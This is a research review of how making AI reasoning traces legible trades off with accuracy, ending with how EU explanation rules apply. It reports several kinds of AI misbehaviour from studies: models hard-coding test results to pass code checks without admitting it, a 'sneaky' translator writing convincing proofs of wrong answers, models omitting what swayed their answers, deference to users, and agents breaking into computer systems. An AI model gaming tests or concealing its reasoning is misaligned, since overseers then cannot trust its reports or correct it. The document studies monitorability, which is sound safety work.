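A 400-word trace with 300 words in the target language gets a score of 0.75. The company added this score directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, going from 75% to 100% of words in the target language adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points. So the model can earn more reward by avoiding a second language even when using one would make a correct answer somewhat more likely.

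To measure how the language reward affects performance, the company trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The traces steadily became less consistent in language without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same in maths and slightly worse in coding. This is direct evidence that the reward can slightly reduce performance, though it comes from one model and two kinds of task. Staying in one language is also a much weaker requirement than writing solutions that a far smaller model can check.

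Other experiments found a conflict between accuracy and language consistency. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reasoning drifts towards the dominant language in the model's original training data as reinforcement learning continues. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a language-consistency reward made a small multilingual model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English.

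*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examines where language mixing comes from. One model that had learned from human examples and preferences switched languages on 8.8% of maths problems written in Chinese. A related model, further trained to produce correct answers, switched on 77.4%, with an average of seven switches per problem. In a separate training run, attempts that mixed languages were correct more often than those that didn't, so training reinforced the mixed attempts.

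Some switches between languages have an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" has a precise meaning in maths, while a common Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless". English also needed fewer tokens.

Blocking English words in responses to Chinese prompts lowered accuracy on a standard set of maths problems by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model had probably seen more questions like these in Chinese, but it still tended to switch to English.

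Blocking words in a finished model may also lower performance more than training the model to use one language from the start. A model that has learned to switch languages when it gets stuck can no longer do so, whereas training could give it time to learn another approach. The 5.6-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much a language reward would lower performance.

The tests also raise doubts about how well the reward worked in R1 itself. On Chinese problems, R1 switched languages 27.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. This contradicts DeepSeek-AI's account, but the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, which may explain the discrepancy.

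### The choice of language

How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in readable text also depends on which language the reader needs. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that restricted the script in which models could reason about logic puzzles. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when models reasoned in the question's own script, and restricting them to Latin or Chinese characters improved it substantially. For Hindi questions, Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model.

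Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing only one of the two. This suggests that, on these puzzles, the models benefited from using a script they handled well rather than from mixing scripts. The mix of scripts in the traces also resembled the mix in the models' internal representations, so the preference was not limited to their written output. Requiring a single language could therefore improve accuracy for English readers while reducing it for Hindi readers.

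Qi and colleagues measured this conflict. They gave six open models maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to think in. The models often didn't follow the instruction. One of the larger models almost always thought in English when asked to think in French. The researchers then started the model's trace with "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", written in the requested language, and let the model continue. The table shows the results for the two largest models. "Match" is how often the trace was in the requested language.

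| Model and questions | Match, instruction only | Match, with opening sentence | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, AIME maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Distilled R1, graduate science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Distilled R1, grade-school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork, AIME maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
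| Skywork, graduate science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork, grade-school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on the harder questions but hardly changed on grade-school maths, partly because the models were already using the requested language for most of the maths questions. The difference also fits Cox and colleagues' finding that models tend to rely less on written reasoning when questions are easy. A developer who tested a language rule only on easy questions could miss the drop in accuracy on harder ones.

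Qi and colleagues trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell. That is a tiny amount of data compared with what these models had seen in English and Chinese, so the result doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is permanent.

A compromise is to keep only some of the text in the reader's language. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training models to reason mostly in English while leaving names, quotations and key terms in Korean. This usually gave better results than reasoning entirely in either language. A Korean reader who knows little English still could not follow most of the argument.

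### Making the reasoning shorter

Developers also train models to write shorter traces, mainly to save time and computing costs. A short trace takes less time to read, but it may leave out the step that a reviewer needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of shortening traces on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

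- A fixed limit cuts off every trace at the same length before scoring the answer, so it puts no pressure on traces that are already short.
- A target length appears in the prompt, and the model loses reward for writing more or less than the target.
- A group comparison rewards correct attempts for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

They used three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and method in all. The training problems came from maths competitions, but the tests covered other subjects.

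To measure faithfulness, they asked whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Another language model, the predictor, saw a question and the tested model's answer. It then predicted the tested model's answer to a related question, with and without the trace. The score is

gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the gain is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The questions included predicting diabetes from medical records and income from census data.

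The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but the amount of shortening did not determine the result:

| Model | Method | Trace length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | about 70% shorter | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Group comparison | 75% shorter | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group comparison | 65% shorter | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The losses occurred mainly because the models had become less consistent. If a model answers "yes" to the same question only 60% of the time, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. The researchers asked each question ten times and found that changes in the gain had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only 0.46 with changes in length.

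On the diabetes records, the training left Olmo3-7B with traces that could mislead a reader about how much its answers depended on glucose. Before the training, the model answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. It named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces, which was accurate. After training with a medium target length, it answered "yes" 91% of the time for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. It still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, although its answers no longer followed glucose as closely. The gain on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

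This measure of faithfulness is stricter in one respect than checking whether a trace matches what the model relied on. If a trace correctly described what decided one answer, but the model would decide differently on another attempt, the measure would count that as a loss of faithfulness. This is a real loss for a reviewer who wants to predict future decisions, but clearer writing would not fix it.

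Some of the loss came from the traces themselves. When the related question had a different answer from the original question, the trace tended to mislead the predictor slightly even before shortening. Shortening made this worse by 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

### What a monitor can still detect

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested *monitorability*, defined here as whether another model can detect, from the trace alone, when something in the prompt has changed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear. In another, a medical question included a sentence favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. The score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the monitor both catches real influences and avoids false alarms.

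The models kept most of this ability. In the test about users' preferences, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter, perhaps because admitting such an influence can take only a sentence. In the medical test, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 with the shortest target, 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

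The loss depended more on how much the training had shortened a model's usual traces than on their final length. With the shortest target, Olmo3-7B still wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under the fixed limit, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A minimum length for traces would therefore be a poor safeguard.

The shortened traces failed in different ways depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B with the shortest target, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the misleading sentence in 40% of responses, up from 6%. In 37% of responses, up from 11%, Qwen3-4B mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. Readers of those traces would see the misleading sentence mentioned but might not realise that it had decided the answer.

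Earlier evidence on length was mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues that found no consistent effect of a length penalty on monitorability, and a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues that found a decline on toy tasks. The newer results help reconcile these findings, since the effect depends on the task and on how severely training shortens the traces. But the newer results come from small models answering single questions, and may not hold for models that carry out long tasks on their own.

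A length penalty doesn't directly target the content of a reasoning trace. Penalising reasoning for how it looks can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, according to other research that Lewis-Lim and colleagues review.

### How useful a trace is to a weaker model

Kirchner and colleagues used a small model to train for legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) use small models to measure it in existing systems. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic questions from law school admission tests.

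To compute their measure, *transfer utility*, the researchers take a trace that led to a correct answer, cut it off at many points and have a weaker model finish the problem from the part before each cut. The main score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cuts. If there were only four cuts, for example, and the weaker model got 30% of problems right after seeing a quarter of each trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score would be 60%.

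A trace could score well by stating the answer in its first line. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation without the sections after the answer first appeared, and the models' rankings stayed similar. They also calculated a second score, based on entropy, for how evenly the useful information is spread through a trace. It is 0 if the weaker model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if its first successes are spread evenly over all points.

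More accurate models tended to write traces that helped weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and the main score. Longer traces tended to help more, but controlling for length only changed the correlation to −0.37. The table ranks the models from most useful traces (1) to least useful (12).

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
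| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

This correlation doesn't show that legibility reduces accuracy. The models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these could affect both accuracy and writing style. A developer who wants cheap, fast answers might train a strong model to write tersely, which would make its traces less helpful to weaker models even if the model would have been just as accurate with fuller traces. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the most accurate models in the table and also produce some of the most useful traces.

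Twelve models are also too few to establish a general pattern. The rank correlation between the table's two columns is only about −0.17, and it becomes about +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI. The published figure presumably uses more detailed data than these averages, but the change in sign shows how much the pattern can depend on one developer's models.

The choice of problems may matter too. The researchers compared traces only on problems that all the large models had solved, which are probably the easier ones. A strong model may skip steps on an easy problem and write them out on a hard one, where a reviewer would need them more.

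Transfer utility seems to capture something useful for checking maths. When the researchers inserted errors into maths traces and asked a small model to find the faulty ones, its warnings were more reliable on traces from models with high transfer utility (correlation 0.90). On graduate science, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. They suggest this is because a small model can check a line of algebra but lacks the knowledge to check a claim about chemistry. They didn't test the traces on people.

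They also scored the traces with *reward models*, which developers use to judge responses during training. Among correct answers, the scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility. Training with such scores would do little to encourage traces that help a weaker model, so transfer utility may be low only because nobody has trained for it. To measure the loss in accuracy from such training, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a reward for transfer utility, as DeepSeek-AI did with its language reward.

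## Rewriting a model's reasoning after the fact

Developers can also leave the model's reasoning unedited and have a second model write a cleaner version for reviewers. The first model can then reason in whatever text gives the best answers. The rewriting need not reduce accuracy, because it starts after the answer exists. However, reviewers then read text that played no part in producing the answer and may not describe the original reasoning.

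### A translator between the solver and the reader

Kim and Lee developed this idea into the *decoupled prover-verifier game*, which separates finding an answer from justifying it. The game has three models:

- The *solver* trains only for correct answers and then stays fixed.
- The *translator* rewrites the solver's working as a proof. In its faithful role it must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role it sees the true answer and writes a convincing proof of a different one.
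- The *verifier* scores each proof, as in the original game.

Training again alternates between the verifier and the model that tries to convince it. The translator writes four versions of each solution. If *v*′ is how many standard deviations a version's score lies above the average of the four, the rewards in the faithful role are:

| Version | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
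| Different answer from the solver's | −2 | −2 |
| Same answer, score above average | *v*′ | −*v*′ |
| Same answer, score average or below | −2 | −2 |

The minus sign in the last column discourages very convincing proofs of wrong answers. But with only four versions, *v*′ can't exceed about 1.7, so −*v*′ is always better than −2. So even when the solver is wrong, the translator does best with a proof that scores slightly above average, and the verifier has to learn to reject it.

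Kim and Lee prove that in an idealised game, the stable outcomes are exactly those where the translator keeps every answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong proof. In their experiment, translation barely changed the solver's accuracy, which fell from 57.0% to 56.9%, or about one problem in a test set of 1,024. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the 22.3% from their version of the original game is rough, because they changed several details of the original method and stopped it after four rounds, but ran their own for eight.

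The 99.8% is also less impressive than it sounds, because "faithful" here means only that the translation has the same answer as the solver. The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translation to end with it, so the translator only has to copy it. The instructions also call for the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on this.

In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave yesterday's 42 books and today's 126, left out the addition, and ended with "168". The sneaky translator gave the same two steps and ended with "126". A reader who checked each written step would find no mistake in either text, and would have to do the addition to tell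 which answer was right.

Kim and Lee describe the translations as shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them on people. The translator can't fix the solver's mistakes, so about 43% of the translated proofs had wrong answers.

A translation could also hide mistakes in reasoning that reached the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions that three leading models gave to hard physics questions. In 24 of them, the final answer was correct but the working contained an error. Most of these errors were minor; only two solutions had a serious flaw in the argument. A translator required to preserve only the answer could remove such errors, which would help a reader who wants a valid proof but mislead one who wants to know how well the solver reasons.

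Yeadon and colleagues also found that the conclusion strongly influences a model checking the working. They gave seven models solutions with wrong answers and told them either the true answer or that the solution's own answer was correct. The models reported errors in the same working 66 percentage points less often when told the solution's answer was correct. Kim and Lee's verifier learns from whether final answers are right, so a high score from it may also reflect the answer more than the steps.

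### Cleaned traces as training data

A developer who has cleaned up a model's reasoning may want to train other models on the result. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether the traces people find clearest are also the best for training. The task was to read a list of dated facts about a person's career and work out, for example, who else employed that person during a particular job.

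They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of text:

- raw reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, kept only where R1 got the answer right
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote with the raw traces in front of it
- short traces that a program assembled by naming the type of question and copying out the relevant fact

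Raw traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. People's ratings of the texts almost reversed this order. The table shows ratings from 1 to 5, which the paper calls medians, though values such as 3.31 look more like averages.

| Statement or question | Raw | Summary | Explanation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
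| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Each person saw five examples of one kind of text. The paper describes four groups of 25 people, 100 in total, but elsewhere says there were 125 people in five groups. It reports ratings for only four groups.

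The study measures "faithfulness" with the third and fourth statements, but a reader can judge both without knowing anything about the model. The second statement is about the model, and readers gave the highest rating on it to text that a program had assembled from the facts. These ratings reflect readers' impressions, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness.

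The accuracy results suggest that cleaning up traces removes something that helps a model learn. That may be length rather than the content of the reasoning. Raw traces are much longer, and a model that learns to write at length before answering has more steps to work out the answer.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a fuller paper by the same researchers, also reports results for models trained on traces that named the wrong type of question and the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. On the career questions, Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% with these wrong traces, 52.9% with correct ones and 60.3% with no traces. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly better with correct traces than with wrong ones (82.0% against 79.3%), but best with none (82.9%). Short, accurate traces didn't help on these questions, so the success of the raw traces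 is weak evidence that their reasoning was responsible.

On a set of real search queries, however, correct traces did better than wrong ones or none. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a 2026 study of grade-school maths, found that training on clean traces substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those in training. But the trained model's written steps became less reliable as problems got longer. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23.

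When developers train on cleaned traces, the main risk is that cleaning removes useful training signal, which they can measure as a drop in accuracy. The cleaned text doesn't affect accuracy if they only display it. The risk is then that the text no longer matches what the model relied on, and detecting this requires a different kind of test.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

One approach is to measure *simulatability*, or how well an explanation helps a person or another model (the *simulator*) predict what the model will do. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used this approach in their test of shortened traces. However, an explanation can make the prediction easy by stating the model's answer without giving a reason for it.

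Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score that allows for this. "Leakage" here means that the explanation gives away the answer, which is different from leakage in concept scores. For each case, they calculate

gain = simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation − its accuracy with the input alone.

They then separate the explanations into those from which the simulator can predict the answer without seeing the input, and those from which it can't. The score, LAS, is

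LAS = ½ × (average gain for explanations that give away the answer + average gain for the rest).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations give away the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower its accuracy from 60% to 45%. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but LAS is only (25 − 15)/2, or 5 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

They tested the score on multiple-choice questions about common sense, using a small language model as the simulator:

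| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model explains every option, then chooses one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model explains first, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The model that explained its answer afterwards had the highest simulator accuracy, but its LAS was indistinguishable from zero. Its explanations helped the simulator mostly by repeating the answer. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same method scored about as well as people did, so explanations written after the answer don't always fail.

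Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, while LAS had no clear relationship with the ratings. This supports the suspicion that raters in studies like Bhambri and colleagues' score text higher when it seems to settle the question.

LAS also has limits. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 cases, the correlation between their scores and the simulator's was only 0.29. LAS also tests predictions on the same input that the explanation describes, so a persuasive argument for the answer could score well even if the model reached that answer another way.

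A related check removes the stated answer and tests whether the rest of the text still leads to it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) applied this check to 26,584 pieces of reasoning that a model had written to explain students' wrong answers. Another model judged 67.3% of them fully realistic, but a fine-tuned model asked to complete the text without its final answer produced the intended wrong answer only 42.9% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to the model that completed the text. The translated library proof would suit this check because its written steps lead to 126 about as naturally as to 168.

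### Whether it predicts what happens when something changes

In a stricter test, the simulator predicts the model's answer to a different input. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. They ran the model with and without the cue. The simulator then read the trace and answer from the run with the cue and predicted the model's answer without the cue. It can do this reliably only if the trace shows whether the cue changed the answer.

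The researchers used the test to choose training data. When a trace misled the simulator, the model rewrote it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely. One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user had said they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered "no" and gave its own moral reasons. Afterwards, it argued for "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered "no". The training aimed only to make the model's deference to users visible, not to stop it.

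To measure success, they combined two rates:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

Hase and Potts report an overall gain of 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of real influences, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy on the questions usually changed by only 1 or 2 points. The rewritten traces were about as long as the originals, at 133 words compared with 137. Reinforcement learning without rewriting lengthened the traces to 187 words and took at least five times as long to reach a similar score.

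Training on rewritten text can strengthen the link between a reasoning trace and the answer if developers select the rewrites by testing what changed the answer. Bhambri and colleagues required their summaries to be short and clear, but they didn't use such a test to choose which ones to keep.

The improvement was narrow, however. When the question was changed in more varied ways, such as asking about gases instead of minerals, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because of the trace. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that argued for an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. A developer can't assume that a model trained to admit one kind of influence will admit others.

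Maths problems allow a similar test without a cue, because a method that explains one answer should also work when the numbers change. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that traces with correct answers predicted the right answer to the changed problem 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for traces with wrong answers. The test was less useful as an automatic check, because it rejected 83.6% of the wrong traces but also 45.5% of the correct ones.

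### Whether information passes through the trace

Researchers can also measure how information reaches the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the reasoning trace and *A* for the answer, and set three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the trace settles the answer, so *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
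- *Necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

Completeness is defined here as it is for a set of concepts, with the prompt as the input and the trace in place of the concepts. A trace is incomplete when a hint in the prompt changes the answer but the trace shows no sign of the hint.

A translation written after the model has answered, and ending with that answer, meets the first two conditions perfectly, because anyone who reads it knows the answer. But it fails the third, necessity, because changing the translation can't change an answer the model has already given. Someone who has only the finished text can't test necessity, so they can't tell whether the model used it.

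Jia and colleagues measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each word. A larger share of sensitivity to the trace indicates that the model uses the trace, while a larger share to the prompt indicates a shortcut. They checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The sensitivity and entropy measures ranked the two models in that order. A different measure of necessity, which recorded how much the answer changed when the model's access to the trace was blocked, ranked them in the opposite order. This is a weak check because, with only two models, a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

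They then changed how models learn without changing the reward. Their most consistent method lets only the words of the trace contribute directly to updates of the model's weights. In one experiment, models had to repair code and could earn full reward by hard-coding the expected results of the tests they could see. Models trained the ordinary way learned to do this and rarely mentioned it. Models trained with the new method still cheated, but they revealed it in their traces much more often.

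In another experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems without hints, then tested it with misleading ones. It followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model and was equally accurate on problems without them. But when it followed a hint, the hint appeared in about 90% of its traces, while the ordinary model's traces revealed less and less as training continued. For these models, making the original trace more informative didn't reduce accuracy, which weakens the argument that developers must choose between good answers and revealing traces. The experiments covered only models with up to 12 billion parameters.

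### The summaries that providers show

Summaries of hidden reasoning are the most widely used form of after-the-fact rewriting. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes them as text that the provider controls and that doesn't quote the reasoning directly. Providers use summaries to give users some insight into the reasoning without overwhelming them or exposing sensitive content. In March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral still showed raw reasoning in their apps and to developers.

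*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a security study, compared Claude models' reasoning summaries with hidden reasoning that the researchers had recovered, and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long. A shorter text can still contain the main steps, so length alone doesn't show that a summary is misleading. More worryingly, in 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus on competition maths problems, the answer appeared before the derivation. The model may have remembered the answer or worked it out internally. A summary that presented only the derivation would make it look as if the derivation had produced the answer.

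In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of access to a model: its internal activity, its raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation that a user finally sees. They argue that each step away from the model can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the doubts, dead ends and corrections that show how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The argument is plausible, but they tested only internal activity and raw traces.

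Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards does not reliably reveal what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning and confirmed that it changed their answers. With the most extreme insertions, the models left this influence out of their later explanations more than 90% of the time.

Raw traces aren't enough by themselves to judge a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models some code, another model's full reasoning about the code's security flaws, that model's conclusion and the reference answer. The panel had to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one of the models studied, the panel was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by labelling everything "correct". A human expert with the same material agreed with the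 original human labels much more often than the panel did.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that reading a reasoning trace can help a monitor only if the trace carries information about the model's output beyond what the prompt gives. By the data processing inequality, a summariser that sees only the prompt and the trace can't increase that information. The summariser can still make the information easier to find, which may matter more to a weak or hurried reader.

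How much summaries help in practice seems to vary. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Algaba and colleagues, who measured how much summaries and full traces help a reader judge whether an answer is correct. The benefit depended substantially on the reader's ability and on whether the reader could see the prompt.

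## What this implies for legibility requirements on advanced AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two duties to explain high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit, as well as safety components of regulated products.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, sets out developers' obligations to *deployers*, the organisations that use their systems. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", but this standard does not apply to explanations of individual outputs. The instructions must describe, "where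 applicable", the system's ability to explain its output and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people.

The other duty falls on deployers. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. A bank customer refused a loan could use it, but a patient whose x-ray a model had graded probably could not, because medical devices come under the Act's product rules.

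Neither article says that an explanation must match what the model relied on. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This standard demands more than clarity, because people can't challenge a factor that the explanation leaves out.

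Most of this is not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

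The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect before then.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had to follow separate rules since August 2025. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published a code of practice for them on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline. Articles 13 and 86 apply to such a model only when it becomes part of a high-risk system.

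In the United States, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with cases of AI agents breaking into computer systems, including a multiday effort by OpenAI's internal agents to get into systems belonging to OpenAI and to the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Their concern is catching misconduct by agents, which requires different evidence from telling a customer why a bank refused a loan.

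### What developers have said about readable reasoning

Developers have not publicly promised to keep reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that they consider how their decisions affect *monitorability*, but this recommendation is not binding. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

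OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough, and acknowledges relying partly on reasoning traces for it. This reliance gives OpenAI a reason to protect the traces, but it isn't a commitment to give up accuracy for them.

OpenAI expects reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this lack of control as reassuring, presumably because a model that can't shape its trace would find it hard to hide anything there. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their traces. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning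 without writing anything down. OpenAI describes both abilities as only imperfect proxies for monitorability.

The UK institute reached a similar view from its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for example after being trained to keep their reasoning short. Still, a law that assumes models will keep reasoning in readable text could be outdated before it takes effect.

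### If explanations must be understandable

The easiest way to meet such a rule is to rewrite the explanation people see without changing the model. A lender could have a second model turn a long reasoning trace into three clear sentences. Accuracy would stay the same, but customers could not tell whether those sentences described what decided their case. Bhambri and colleagues' ratings showed that people can feel they understand a model from text it did not produce.

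With concept scores, the equivalent edit is to show only the five concepts with the largest weights, but Srivastava and colleagues found that those five alone can imply a different prediction.

The rule reduces accuracy much more if it applies to the reasoning itself. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the legibility tax, meaning the accuracy lost to make reasoning legible, was about 20 percentage points. Qi and colleagues' largest models lost up to 15 points when they had to think in the reader's language. Those models were weaker than today's, so the figures are poor estimates of the loss for a leading system, but they show why a developer with a choice would rewrite the displayed explanation and leave the reasoning alone.

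A better rule would test whether readers can use an explanation to predict the model's decisions, rather than how clear they find it. For example, a tester could show people the model's explanation for refusing a loan to an applicant with missed payments, ask what it would have decided without the missed payments, then run the model to check their answers. An explanation that reads well but names the wrong reason would tend to fail. The test requires no change to the model, but assembling a panel of readers takes time and money.

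### If explanations must be complete

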